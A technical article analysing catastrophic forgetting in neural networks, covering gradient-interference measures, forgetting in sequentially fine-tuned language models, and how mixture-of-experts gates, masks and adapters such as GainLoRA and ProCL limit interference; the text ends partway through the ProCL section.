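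The two accounts agree exactly when the steps become infinitely small. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, used the fact that the change in a loss over training equals the integral of its gradient along the path that the parameters take. They split this integral by parameter, to estimate how much each parameter had contributed to learning a task. The same fact applies to A's loss while the model trains on B. Under continuous gradient descent, the parameters move in the direction $-g_B$, so

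$$L_A(\text{end}) - L_A(\text{start}) = -\int \langle g_A, g_B\rangle\, d\tau$$

where $\tau$ is training time (the learning rate times the number of steps) and both gradients are those at the current parameters. Forgetting is exactly minus the integral of the gradient interaction along the path.

In the example, let $u$ be the distance moved towards B's solution, which goes from 0 to 1.6. A's gradient is $(-0.6u,\ 0)$ and B's is $(1.6-u)\times(0.6,\ 0.8)$, so their product is $-0.36\,u\,(1.6-u)$. This is zero at the start, because the model has learned A, and zero again at the end, because it has learned B. In between it is negative, reaching −0.23 halfway. The speed of movement is $1.6 - u$, which cancels that factor in the integral and leaves

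$$\int_0^{1.6} 0.36\,u\,du = 0.4608$$

Computing the product at both checkpoints, before and after B, would give zero twice.

Real training takes finite steps, and then some of the harm happens through curvature within a step. For gradient descent on B in the example, the split depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Sum of first-order terms | Curvature within steps | Total forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
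| 0.01 | 0.4585 | 0.0023 | 0.4608 |
| 0.1 | 0.4365 | 0.0243 | 0.4608 |
| 0.5 | 0.3072 | 0.1536 | 0.4608 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4608 | 0.4608 |

At a learning rate of 1, a single step reaches B's solution, and the first-order term is zero.

The language models that Ruscio and colleagues trained mostly resemble the upper rows. In the run where the loss from abandoning the old answers rose by 10.5 nats, the first-order terms for all 128 updates, computed from Adam's actual steps, sum to 8.5 nats. In one run of Pythia-410M, however, the first-order terms summed to a fall of 0.46 nats, while the loss rose by 0.14. Both curvature and some numerical error contribute to that gap. In a separate experiment, a single update raised the old task's loss by 0.29 nats, although to first order it should have lowered it by 0.13.

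With routing, a small inner product at the start of training on task B therefore does not bound how much the model forgets task A. A bound on forgetting has to limit the inner product throughout that training, with A's gradient evaluated at the current parameters. With Adam, the direction of the actual step replaces $-g_B$ in the product.

### Near-zero cosines in large models

In large models, the cosine between two tasks' gradients is often close to zero. That alone doesn't show that the tasks have no effect on each other, because random directions in a space with many dimensions also have a cosine close to zero. If we rotate the axes so that one direction is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the cosine is the first entry of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be $1/d$. The cosine is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$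 in size. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give the same scaling in *Mathematics of Data Science*. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of such angles, including the most extreme ones among many vectors.

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.003 for the LoRA adapter with 131,072 parameters and 0.000016 for a model with four billion. A cosine of −0.01 in the larger model would be hard to distinguish from zero on a chart that runs from −1 to 1, but it is over 600 times the typical size for random directions. This ratio overstates how unusual the cosine is, because real gradients tend to concentrate in far fewer directions than there are parameters. Still, a cosine "close to zero" isn't meaningful without some idea of what chance would produce.

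Noise also pushes measured cosines towards zero. Suppose two tasks' true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, but each batch adds noise of length 10 in a random direction. In a large model, the noise hardly changes the inner product, but it lengthens both gradients to about 10, so the measured cosine is about −0.5/101, or −0.005. The conflict still adds up over many training steps, while the noise mostly cancels.

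An inner product near zero can also be the sum of large terms with opposite signs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*One Step, One Lead*, 2026) found this when they compared gradients for maths and open-ended chat in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. Large positive terms from some parts of the layer offset large negative terms from others, so the overall cosine was close to zero even in cases with quite different amounts of damage. This matters for routing because gates scale different blocks by different amounts. If two blocks contribute +5 and −5, a gate that halves only the first turns a total of zero into −2.5.

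### Interference between consecutive updates

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a cosine at one checkpoint predicts the damage from the next update. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. They ran 32 trials from the same starting weights with different prompts, each taking one step on maths and then one on chat. They measured damage by how much the chat step raised the log-loss on a separate set of maths answers.

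The conflict score was the size of the cosine if it was negative, and zero otherwise. Its rank correlation with damage was −0.19. A version in which positive and negative contributions from different parts of the network could not cancel did no better, at −0.22. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but a useful measure of conflict should have a positive one.

They then compared how the two steps changed the model's outputs. For every token in another set of maths answers, let $u$ be the change in log-probability from the maths step and $d$ the change from the chat step. Their backtracking score sums $-u\,d$ over the tokens with negative $u$ and positive $d$, then divides by the number of tokens. It is large when the chat step raises the probability of tokens that the maths step had just made less likely. Its correlation with damage was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to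 0.69).

Orthogonal updates can still reverse each other's effects on outputs. In the two-parameter model, the updates $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have an inner product of zero, but on task A's input, $(1, 0)$, the first raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Lin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for language models. For small parameter updates $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the product of the two changes in log-probability, averaged over tokens, is approximately $\delta_1^{\top}F\,\delta_2$. The matrix $F$ gives more weight to directions with a strong effect on those tokens, whereas the plain inner product weights all directions equally.

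The cosine was unlikely to score well in this experiment, though. The score treats all positive cosines alike, and nine of the 16 trials in one plot had a positive cosine. More importantly, Lin and colleagues kept Adam's state from the maths step. With their settings, Adam's running average at the chat step is 0.09 times the maths gradient plus 0.10 times the chat gradient, so nearly half of the "chat" direction comes from maths. The cosine between the two fresh gradients does not describe that step. The result is a good reason not to rely on such cosines in practice, but it doesn't count against the path integral, which uses the optimiser's actual step.

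Backtracking is also harder to prevent than to measure, because it can be computed only after both steps have happened. Lin and colleagues' training method uses only $u$. Among tokens with negative $u$, its value predicted which would rebound only slightly better than chance (area under the curve 0.567, where guessing gives 0.5). On the dense model Qwen3-8B-Base, the method reached an average score of 0.3735, compared with 0.3511 for ordinary joint training. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model raised joint training's score to 0.3700, so this much simpler change achieved most of the gain.

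### How a language model forgot maths

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) studied longer training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking by reinforcement learning on code, then maths, then question answering (QA), then creative writing, with 5,120 examples for each. At each stage they kept the checkpoint that did best on the current task. The last column of the table shows the scores after another short stage of maths training.

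| Test score | Start | After code | After maths | After QA | After writing | After maths again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| QA | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |

Maths lost 6.59 points during QA training and another 2.24 during writing. Code lost 2.20 points by the end of the writing stage, and QA lost none. BWT for the four-task sequence averages these losses to about −3.7, which shows little of how uneven the forgetting was.

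The cosine between the maths and QA gradients stayed close to zero. When Ding and colleagues computed it separately for each attention and feed-forward module, some modules showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement, although these cosines were also small. They measured all of these gradients in a different run that trained on the four tasks together. The measurements therefore don't establish that the gradients were orthogonal along the path from the maths checkpoint to the QA checkpoint, which determines forgetting. In the joint run, training on maths data kept correcting the model, and its maths score ended at 64.80.

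To test whether the tasks had changed the same weights, Ding and colleagues trained a separate model on each task. Between 77% and 89% of parameters changed by less than a ten-millionth. For each task, they took the 10% of neurons in each feed-forward layer that had changed most, and measured the overlap between tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of tasks. When they instead used the 10% of neurons most active on each task's inputs, the overlap between maths and QA was 0.515. Writing overlapped less with the other tasks, at 0.263 to 0.296.

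Two random sets of 10% would have an overlap of about 0.05, so an overlap of 0.19 is well above chance and means that about a third of the neurons in one set are also in the other. For maths and QA, an overlap of 0.515 means that they share about two-thirds of their most active neurons. The tasks therefore changed some of the same neurons, but shared many more of the neurons they used. When code and maths both changed a neuron heavily, they mostly moved it in the same direction. On average, maths and QA moved such neurons in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

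Order made a large difference too. In a run that trained on QA first and maths second, the QA score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. The inner product at any one set of weights is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why order mattered. But the two runs passed through different weights, and QA had gained less than three points from its own training, so it had little improvement to lose.

#### Undoing part of the QA update

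The most direct evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who took the model after QA training and, without training it further, reset selected neurons to their values from before QA. They ranked neurons by the product of three scores: how active the neuron was on both tasks, how much QA training had changed it, and how strongly the maths and QA changes pointed in opposite directions.

| Neurons reset | Share of units | Maths | Part of the drop recovered | Change in QA |
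|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| random | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| all three scores | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| without activity | 1.3% | 61.11 | 18.3% | +0.04 |
| without size of change | 1.3% | 60.55 | 9.9% | −0.05 |
| without direction | 1.3% | 60.53 | 9.6% | +0.04 |
| with attention units added | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

Resetting 9.8% of the units recovered more than half of the lost maths score and barely lowered the QA score. This is decent evidence that much of the harm came from a small part of the update, and that QA performance hardly depended on that part. The evidence that shared activity matters is weaker, because leaving out the shared-activity score reduced the recovery by only two percentage points (0.14 points on the maths tests). With a single training run per setting, a gap that small could easily be noise.

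Ding and colleagues explain the damage with the same identity as Störk, a gradient term plus a path-averaged curvature term. To test this, they measured the curvature of the maths objective along the direction that the 9.8% reset removes. At the maths checkpoint, it was 4.5 times the curvature along random directions spread over the layers in the same way, and 7.4 times that along unrestricted random directions. After 150 steps of QA training, the ratios had fallen to 1.3 and 2.2. At the QA checkpoint, the curvature along this direction was negative. The maths objective was therefore unusually sensitive to this direction when QA training began, but they did not measure the path average, so we don't know how much of the 6.59-point drop the curvature term explains.

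A second round of maths training brought the maths score back to 66.04, with little change on the other tasks. The average over the four tasks was then 66.39, compared with 65.62 for joint training and 65.82 for a short final stage on all four tasks. The chosen checkpoint came after 135 steps, so the second round was three-quarters as long as the original 180-step maths stage. On a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 45 steps were enough, but QA training had lowered its maths score by only 0.58 points. Returning to an old task also requires that task's data, which sequential fine-tuning does not otherwise need.

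### Separate edits, shared units

The main lesson of this experiment for routing is that two tasks can interfere even when they change mostly different weights, because a task's outputs also depend on weights that its own training doesn't change. Suppose a model outputs $p + q$ for both tasks, but task A trains only $p$ and task B trains only $q$. Both parameters start at zero. Task A has target 1, so training on it sets $p = 1$. Task B has target −1, so training on it next sets $q = -2$. The two changes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$, are orthogonal, but the output for A is now −1 instead of 1, and its loss has risen from 0 to 2.

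The path integral gives the right answer here if A's gradient includes the entry for $q$, which is nonzero during training on B even though A was never allowed to train $q$. An inner product computed only from the weights each task may train would be zero throughout. A gate therefore protects task A from changes to a block only if it removes that block from the computation of A's outputs, not just from the updates made during A's training.

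Routed networks usually also contain parts that every task uses. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each broad category of data has its own weights but all categories share one matrix, the value map. Further training on one category, under continuous gradient descent, changes both that category's weights and the value map. The paper proves that the change in the value map is the only source of forgetting on the other categories. In this model, freezing the value map removes this forgetting without reducing what the network can represent, because the separate weights can already represent everything the value map could add.

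Large mixture-of-experts models may have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues trained one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on maths, code, instruction following and chat together. With standard reinforcement learning, its code score fell from 0.331 to 0.260, even though code made up a quarter of the training examples. Three methods designed to reduce interference, including their own, raised the score to between 0.384 and 0.453, so the model could learn from the code data. The router did not prevent the loss under standard training, although the training was joint rather than sequential and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the experts from those of the shared layers.

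## How a gate scales the interaction between tasks

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, argued that interference makes a single network learn slowly and generalise poorly when it is trained on different subtasks on different occasions. In the mixture of experts they proposed, training on a case changes only the gating network (now usually called the router) and the experts it chose for that case, so experts that handle quite different cases keep their weights.

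They also explained why earlier systems of this kind tended to spread each case over many experts. Those systems blended the experts' outputs and compared the blend with the target $d$. With gates $p_i$ and outputs $o_i$, the derivative of the squared error for expert $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o_i}\Big\lVert d - \sum_j p_j o_j\Big\rVert^2 = -2\,p_i\Big(d - \sum_j p_j o_j\Big)$$

The bracket contains every expert's output, so a change in one expert changes the error for all the others. Suppose two experts with gates of 0.5 both output the correct answer, 1. If training on other cases moves the second expert's output to −1, the blend falls to 0, and the first expert receives an error of 1 although its output is still right. Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert against the target separately, which changes the derivative to $-2p_i(d - o_i)$ and leaves the first expert's error at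 zero. Their simulations used a logarithmic variant that trains the best-fitting expert fastest. Today's MoE layers mostly blend outputs, so they have this coupling too.

To classify four vowels from 75 speakers, mixtures of four and eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for single networks of two sizes. All four systems classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In a follow-up with ten vowels, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) found that the mixture also made fewer errors on new speakers than a single network (15.1% compared with 23.3%, using only the two basic sound frequencies as input). By the end of training, the gating network nearly always gave one expert a gate near 1. But these systems trained on all the vowels together, so the results concern interference within joint training and don't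 measure forgetting in a sequence.

### The gating rule

Both derivatives above contain the factor $p_i$, and the same factor appears in any gated layer. Let the layer's output for task $t$ be $y = \sum_n a_{t,n}E_n(x;\theta_n)$, where $a_{t,n}$ is the task's gate for block $n$ and $\theta_n$ are the block's parameters. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, and $J_n$ for the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to $\theta_n$. By the chain rule, which Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, write out for MoE layers,

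$$g_{t,n} = a_{t,n}\,J_n^{\top}\delta = a_{t,n}\,\hat g_{t,n}$$

Here $\hat g_{t,n}$ is the gradient without the gate's factor. Different blocks have different parameters, so the inner product of two tasks' gradients is a sum over blocks:

$$\langle g_t, g_{t'}\rangle = \sum_n a_{t,n}\,a_{t',n}\,\langle \hat g_{t,n}, \hat g_{t',n}\rangle$$

When the model trains on task B after task A, B's gate scales how much a gradient step changes the block's weights, and A's gate scales how much that change affects A's output. If either gate is zero, the step does not affect A's output through that block.

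This form assumes each task uses the same gates for all its inputs. If the gates vary from input to input, as they do in MoE layers, the product of gates has to stay inside the average over pairs of examples. Multiplying the two tasks' average gates gives the right answer only if gates and gradients don't vary together.

The gates also affect $\hat g$, because they change the output and therefore the error. So halving a gate doesn't simply halve the block's contribution. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that their method, which groups training examples by gradient, compares the gradients produced by the current routing, not those another routing would produce. The sum covers only the gated parameters. The router and any shared layers add their own inner products, which no gate factor reduces.

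The rule is simplest when the router blends weights. If the layer uses a merged matrix $W_t = \sum_n a_{t,n}W_n$, the gradient for each block is $a_{t,n}$ times the gradient for the merged matrix. All blocks then share the same $\hat g_t$, which comes out of the sum:

$$\langle g_t, g_{t'}\rangle_F = \Big(\sum_n a_{t,n}\,a_{t',n}\Big)\,\langle \hat g_t, \hat g_{t'}\rangle_F$$

The number in brackets is the gate overlap, which is also the coefficient in Le and Venkatesh's bound for ProCL. For blended outputs with non-negative gates, the overlap only limits the interaction, which can be at most the overlap times the largest $|\langle \hat g_{t,n}, \hat g_{t',n}\rangle|$ of any block.

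### Smaller updates or separate ones

A small gate overlap can mean that two tasks use different blocks, or that the gates shrink every update. A task's overlap with itself, $\sum_n a_{t,n}^2$, helps distinguish these cases. The ratio in the table below is the overlap between two tasks divided by the geometric mean of their self-overlaps, which equals the cosine between their gate vectors.

| Gates for A | Gates for B | Overlap | Self-overlap | Ratio |
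|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The uniform gates in the top row don't separate the tasks. Both tasks use the same merged matrix, and a gradient step moves it a quarter as far as it would move a single ungated matrix. A learning rate four times as high would undo the difference. With 100 blocks and uniform gates, the overlap would be 0.01, but both tasks would still use the same merged matrix.

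For blended weights, this comparison holds over a whole training run, as long as the gates stay fixed. Plain gradient descent on B changes block $n$ by $a_{B,n}D$, where $D$ is the same matrix for every block. Adding up the blocks with each task's gates gives

$$\Delta W_A = \Big(\sum_n a_{A,n}a_{B,n}\Big)D \qquad\qquad \Delta W_B = \Big(\sum_n a_{B,n}^2\Big)D$$

In the middle row of the table, A's merged matrix therefore moves 31% as far as B's. If B needs a certain change in its own matrix to learn its task, forgetting depends on this percentage rather than on the raw overlap of 0.16.

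When the two self-overlaps differ, the order of the tasks matters, but the cosine is the same in either order. Suppose A uses only the first block and B uses all four equally. The overlap is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.5. B's self-overlap is also 0.25, so if B is trained after A, it moves A's matrix as far as its own, and the gate gives the more specialised earlier task no protection. If A is trained after B, it moves B's matrix only a quarter as far as its own.

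Adam can remove the benefit of soft gates altogether. This happens in the middle row's example if the gates are fixed and Adam's running averages are reset before task B. B's gate multiplies every gradient for a block by the same number. That number scales both Adam's average gradient $m$ and the square root of its average squared gradient $v$, so it cancels when Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$ (unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters). Every block then moves by the same amount, $D'$, whatever B's gate. Since A's gates sum to one, A's merged matrix also moves by $D'$, exactly as far as B's, which raises the 31% to 100%.

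Real routers give different inputs different gates, and Adam's running averages may carry over from task A, so the cancellation usually won't be this complete. The effect is still a good reason to doubt any argument that small soft gates limit interference if it assumes plain gradient descent. A gate of exactly zero is safer because it leaves Adam no new gradient to rescale.

### Masks and top-k routing

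A hard mask sets every gate to 0 or 1. If no block has a gate of 1 for both tasks, the tasks' interaction on the gated parameters is exactly zero throughout training.

Masks can prevent interference without being disjoint, as Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, showed. Their method, HAT, learns one number per unit for each task, passes it through a sigmoid, and multiplies the unit's output by the result. During each pass through the data, HAT makes the sigmoid steeper, so the gates start near ½ and end close to 0 or 1. For a later task, it multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by

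$$1 - \min(a_i,\, a_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the highest gates that any earlier task gave the two units. With gates of exactly 0 and 1, this freezes a weight if earlier tasks used both of its units. If task A used only one of them, the weight may still change, but A's mask switches the other unit off, so the change can't reach A's output. The later task can still use A's units as they are, which a design with disjoint masks would rule out.

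On random sequences of eight image datasets, HAT reduced forgetting by 45% to 80% compared with existing methods. It needs to know which task an input belongs to, because it has to select that task's mask. It also uses up units as tasks accumulate. To slow this down, a penalty discourages each task from claiming new units, while reusing old ones costs nothing. Masks between 0 and 1 let later tasks adjust old weights a little, at the price of some forgetting. (Serrà and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent. Adam would largely cancel a constant partial factor here too.)

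Top-$k$ routing sets gates to zero only for individual inputs. With eight experts and two picked at random for each input, two inputs share no expert 54% of the time. But if both tasks spread their inputs evenly over all eight experts, their average gates are identical and the ratio is 1.

Balanced use of the experts is not evidence that they separate the tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a router that picks experts at random balances the load perfectly but contains no information about the task. In their experiments, load-balancing penalties evened out the load but barely changed how much a single task dominated each expert's gradients. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) likewise found diffuse routing with or without such a penalty.

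### The chance that two tasks pick the same expert

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into bounds in *One Model for All Tasks*, for an agent that learns many games and control tasks at once. They define the conflict between two tasks as the negative cosine similarity of their gradients, and $G$ as the largest conflict two tasks can have on a single expert.

Their most general result, Theorem E.1, is a version of the overlap ratio. Each task has a vector whose entries are the gate for each expert times the length of the ungated gradient there. The conflict over the whole layer is at most $G$ times the cosine between the two tasks' vectors. The proof bounds the negative inner product on each expert by $G$ times the product of the two gradient lengths, sums over the experts, and divides by the product of the full gradients' lengths. If two tasks use the experts in the same proportions,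 the cosine is 1 and the bound is $G$. The theorem doesn't establish Pu and colleagues' claim that the bound is strictly lower for an MoE layer than for an ordinary layer, because the cosine can be 1 and because $G$ describes conflict on the experts, which may differ from the conflict in an ordinary layer.

Theorem E.3 covers a layer of $M$ experts in which each input uses one. Tasks $i$ and $j$ have preferred sets of $k_i$ and $k_j$ experts, with $U$ experts in both sets. A task picks uniformly from its own set with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and uniformly from the remaining experts with probability $\varepsilon$, which is of order $1/d$ for inputs of dimension $d$. Then

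$$\mathbb{E}[\text{conflict}_{i,j}] \;\le\; G\,\big(P^{(1)}+P^{(2)}+P^{(3)}\big) \;\approx\; G\,\frac{U}{k_i k_j} + O(G/d)$$

The proof computes the chance that both tasks pick the same expert:

- $P^{(1)}$ covers the $U$ experts in both sets. Each task picks a given one with probability of about $1/k_i$ or $1/k_j$, so the total is about $U/(k_ik_j)$.
- $P^{(2)}$ covers experts in only one set. One of the tasks has to pick outside its own set, which adds a factor of order $1/d$.
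- $P^{(3)}$ covers experts in neither set. Both tasks have to pick outside their sets, which adds a factor of order $1/d^2$.

If the gate picks different experts for the two tasks, their gradients share no parameters and the conflict is zero. If it picks the same expert, the conflict is at most $G$, so the bound is $G$ times the probability of a shared pick. This argument requires the two picks to be independent, a condition missing from the theorem. The printed formula for $P^{(2)}$ uses the wrong set sizes for some experts when $k_i \ne k_j$, but this affects only the small terms.

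The main term, $U/(k_ik_j)$, is the gate overlap of two tasks that spread their routing evenly over their own sets, and it has the same weakness. Suppose both tasks use the same four experts. The theorem gives a bound of $G/4$, although nothing separates the tasks. That is right for one random input from each task, because the two inputs pick different experts three times out of four. But training averages over a batch. If task $i$'s average gradient points along some vector $v$ on each expert and task $j$'s along $-v$, the cosine between the full gradients is −1, so the conflict is 1, not ¼. The raw inner product falls to a quarter, but so does each task's inner product with itself. Theorem E.1 gives the correct limit for this case, $G$.

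The theorem also assumes that the router sends different tasks to different experts. Pu and colleagues base this assumption on an earlier analysis of supervised classification, in which a router learns to send different clusters of inputs to different experts, and on their own hypothesis that separate tasks form separate clusters. They train all the tasks together, so the router keeps receiving data from each one. In sequential fine-tuning, the router receives data only from the new task, and the theorem has no term for how the old task's set of experts may change.

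At the start of training, when routing is still random, Theorem E.2 bounds the expected conflict by $G$ times the chance that at least two tasks share an expert. With eight tasks and eight experts, as in the paper's measurements on eight Atari games, this chance is 99.8%, so the bound is nearly useless there. In those measurements, the MoE layer had less conflict than the ordinary layer it replaced, but conflict at the output of the shared image encoder was about the same. Within the MoE layer, most of the conflict was in an additional expert that processed every input, while the eight routed experts had almost none. This fits the gating rule, since an expert that is always on has a gate of 1 for every task.

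### Experts with orthogonal weights

Yin, Dong and colleagues, in *Spectral Mixture-of-Experts for Continual Learning*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, make the experts' weight changes orthogonal by construction. A Fourier transform rewrites a matrix as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Spectral MoE gives each expert its own set of frequencies and trains only the coefficients for that set:

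$$\Delta W_n = F\,(S_n \odot \Theta_n)\,F^{H}$$

$F$ is the Fourier matrix, $F^H$ is its conjugate transpose, $\Theta_n$ holds the coefficients, and the mask $S_n$ has a 1 for each of expert $n$'s frequencies and a 0 elsewhere. The Fourier transform preserves inner products, so $\langle \Delta W_n, \Delta W_m\rangle_F$ equals the inner product of the masked coefficients. No two experts share a frequency, so every term in that inner product is zero when $n \neq m$.

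Ordinary experts already have separate parameters, and Spectral MoE also makes its experts' effects on the layer's weight matrix orthogonal. This is different from a small gate overlap, because two tasks can still use, and overwrite, the same expert.

Orthogonal changes can also disturb an old task when its inputs activate the experts. In the supplement to *Spectral Mixture-of-Experts for Continual Learning*, the authors take the change $\delta W_n$ that later training makes to each expert, keep the router fixed, and split half the mean squared change in the old task's outputs into two parts:

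$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert\sum_n a_n\,\delta W_n x\Big\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\sum_n \mathbb{E}\big[a_n^2\lVert\delta W_n x\rVert^2\big] + \sum_{n<m}\mathbb{E}\big[a_n a_m\langle\delta W_n x,\, \delta W_m x\rangle\big]$$

The self-terms in the first sum measure what each expert's change does alone, and the cross-terms in the second sum measure how the changes combine. Orthogonality can remove only the cross-terms.

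If two experts have gates of 0.5 and changes $\delta W_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\delta W_2 = (0, 1)$, each moves the output by 0.5 on the input $(1, 1)$, for a total of 1. Half the square of that total is 0.5, of which the self-terms contribute 0.25 and the cross-term 0.25, even though the two changes are orthogonal. On the input $(1, -1)$, the self-terms still contribute 0.25 but the cross-term is −0.25, so if the two inputs are equally common, the cross-term averages to zero. In general, orthogonal changes make the cross-terms average to zero only when the input features are uncorrelated, equally large, and don't vary systematically with the gates.

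In tests of ordinary LoRA experts on 55 pairs of earlier and later tasks, with the old task's router restored, the cross-terms made up about 5% of the total disturbance on average and 21% at most. The old task's accuracy fell in 46 of the 55 pairs, by up to 2.22 points. Orthogonality therefore targets a small part of the disturbance, and the self-terms account for nearly all the rest.

The full method was tested on 11 image datasets in sequence, from aircraft types to scenes, with the pretrained model CLIP and no task labels at test time. It has 32 experts and uses four for each input. Average accuracy after the last task was 86.3%, compared with 86.2% for the best earlier method, MoE-Adapters++. Besides using the masks, the method projects the router's updates away from old inputs and limits how much the experts that mattered for old tasks can change. Without these two projections, accuracy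 was 80.2%. Replacing the spectral experts with LoRA experts in the full method roughly doubled the average forgetting rate, from 0.91% to 1.81%. Because the cross-terms were so small, much of that difference may come from something other than orthogonality, perhaps the smaller number of trainable parameters.

### Keeping a new adapter silent on old inputs

The self-terms vanish if the old task's gate for the changed expert is zero. Liang and Li (2025) base GainLoRA on this condition in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*. GainLoRA adds a new LoRA adapter and a small gating network for each task and freezes all the old ones. Many earlier methods also add an adapter per task but sum them, which is equivalent to a gate of 1 for every input. The new adapter then changes the outputs on old inputs even though the old adapters are unchanged.

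GainLoRA has no old examples with which to train the new gate towards zero, so it constrains the gate's weights. The gate's input is the average of the text's token embeddings, which passes through a few layers to a single number $b$. The gate is then

$$f(b) = |2\,\text{sigmoid}(b) - 1|$$

which is 0 at $b = 0$. Before training, GainLoRA removes from the last layer's weights any component along the features that old tasks produced there, so $b = 0$ for old inputs. During training, it removes such components from the updates to every layer of the gate.

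The gate then stays at zero on old inputs, by induction over its layers. The embeddings that enter the first layer don't depend on the gate's weights. If a layer's inputs on old texts are unchanged and its update is orthogonal to them, its outputs are unchanged, and so are the next layer's inputs. In practice, GainLoRA stores only the main directions of the old features, so this holds only approximately. After the last of 15 tasks, the new gate's values clustered around 0 on old inputs and near 1 on new ones.

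Liang and Li combined GainLoRA with O-LoRA and InfLoRA, two existing methods that restrict the new adapter's directions. The table shows results for the language model T5-Large on one sequence of 15 tasks, including summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis. Forgetting is the average drop from each earlier task's best score.

| Method | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
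| one adapter for all tasks | 7.30 | 47.60 |
| O-LoRA, gates fixed at 1 | 26.37 | 19.15 |
| O-LoRA with GainLoRA | 47.84 | 2.26 |
| O-LoRA with unconstrained gates | 26.32 | 26.00 |
| InfLoRA, gates fixed at 1 | 39.78 | 7.64 |
| InfLoRA with GainLoRA | 46.21 | 2.40 |
| InfLoRA with unconstrained gates | 36.75 | 12.18 |

Across two models and two task orders, adding trainable gates without the constraints increased forgetting in all four comparisons for O-LoRA but reduced it in three of the four for InfLoRA. Adding gates with the constraints reduced forgetting in all eight. The reductions were much smaller on sequences of 15 classification tasks, where O-LoRA forgot only about 4 points without gates.

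The constraints can limit what a new task learns when its inputs resemble old ones. If a new task used exactly the same texts as an old one but required different answers, its gate would be zero on all of them, and the new adapter could neither affect the output nor receive a gradient. Different instructions in the prompt help avoid this extreme because they change the average embedding. But each task adds directions that later gates cannot use, and Liang and Li acknowledge that the accumulated constraints could eventually hinder new learning.

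## The program-routing bound and its proof

ProCL (Le and Venkatesh, May 2026) routes tasks to different parts of a single fixed-size LoRA adapter, whereas GainLoRA adds an adapter for each task. Le and Venkatesh's proof that this routing limits interference fails at one step. A weaker version of the result can be proved, but it applies to a model that still has its router, and ProCL removes the router after training.

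### How ProCL builds its adapter

ProCL splits $W$, one of a LoRA adapter's two factors, into $N$ programs $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(N)}$. $W$ has $R$ rows (the rank) and $D$ columns, so each program has $r = R/N$ rows. In the question-answering experiments, $R = 16$ and $N = 4$, which gives four rows per program. The earlier *Neurocoder* (Le and Venkatesh, 2020) also assembles network weights from stored programs, but it keeps them in an external memory, whereas ProCL's programs are rows of the adapter.

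For each training batch, ProCL blends the programs as follows:

1. It averages the token vectors of each text, and a small encoder turns the average into $N$ queries, one for each of the router's $N$ heads. (These are separate from the language model's attention heads.)
2. Head $h$ compares its query with its own set of $N$ learned keys, one per program. The softmax of the results, averaged over the batch, gives $\bar\alpha_{h,n}$, the weight that head $h$ puts on program $n$.
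3. Each head blends the programs into a new block of $r$ rows, with a gate $a_{h,n}$ for each program:

$$\hat W_h = \sum_n a_{h,n}\,W^{(n)}$$

4. ProCL stacks the $N$ blends into a matrix $\hat W$ of the same shape as $W$.

The gate $a_{h,n}$ is the routing weight $\bar\alpha_{h,n}$ times the program's scale $\sigma(s_n)$, where $s_n$ is a learned number and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With two programs, head 1 might use routing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while head 2 uses 0.2 and 0.8. Every program can therefore appear in every block of $\hat W$, which matters for the proof. Because a batch in sequential fine-tuning normally comes from one task, the averaged weights act roughly as gates for the whole task.

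The factor that the model actually runs during training also includes a frozen copy of the old one:

$$W_{\text{exec}} = \gamma W_{\text{orig}} + \hat W$$

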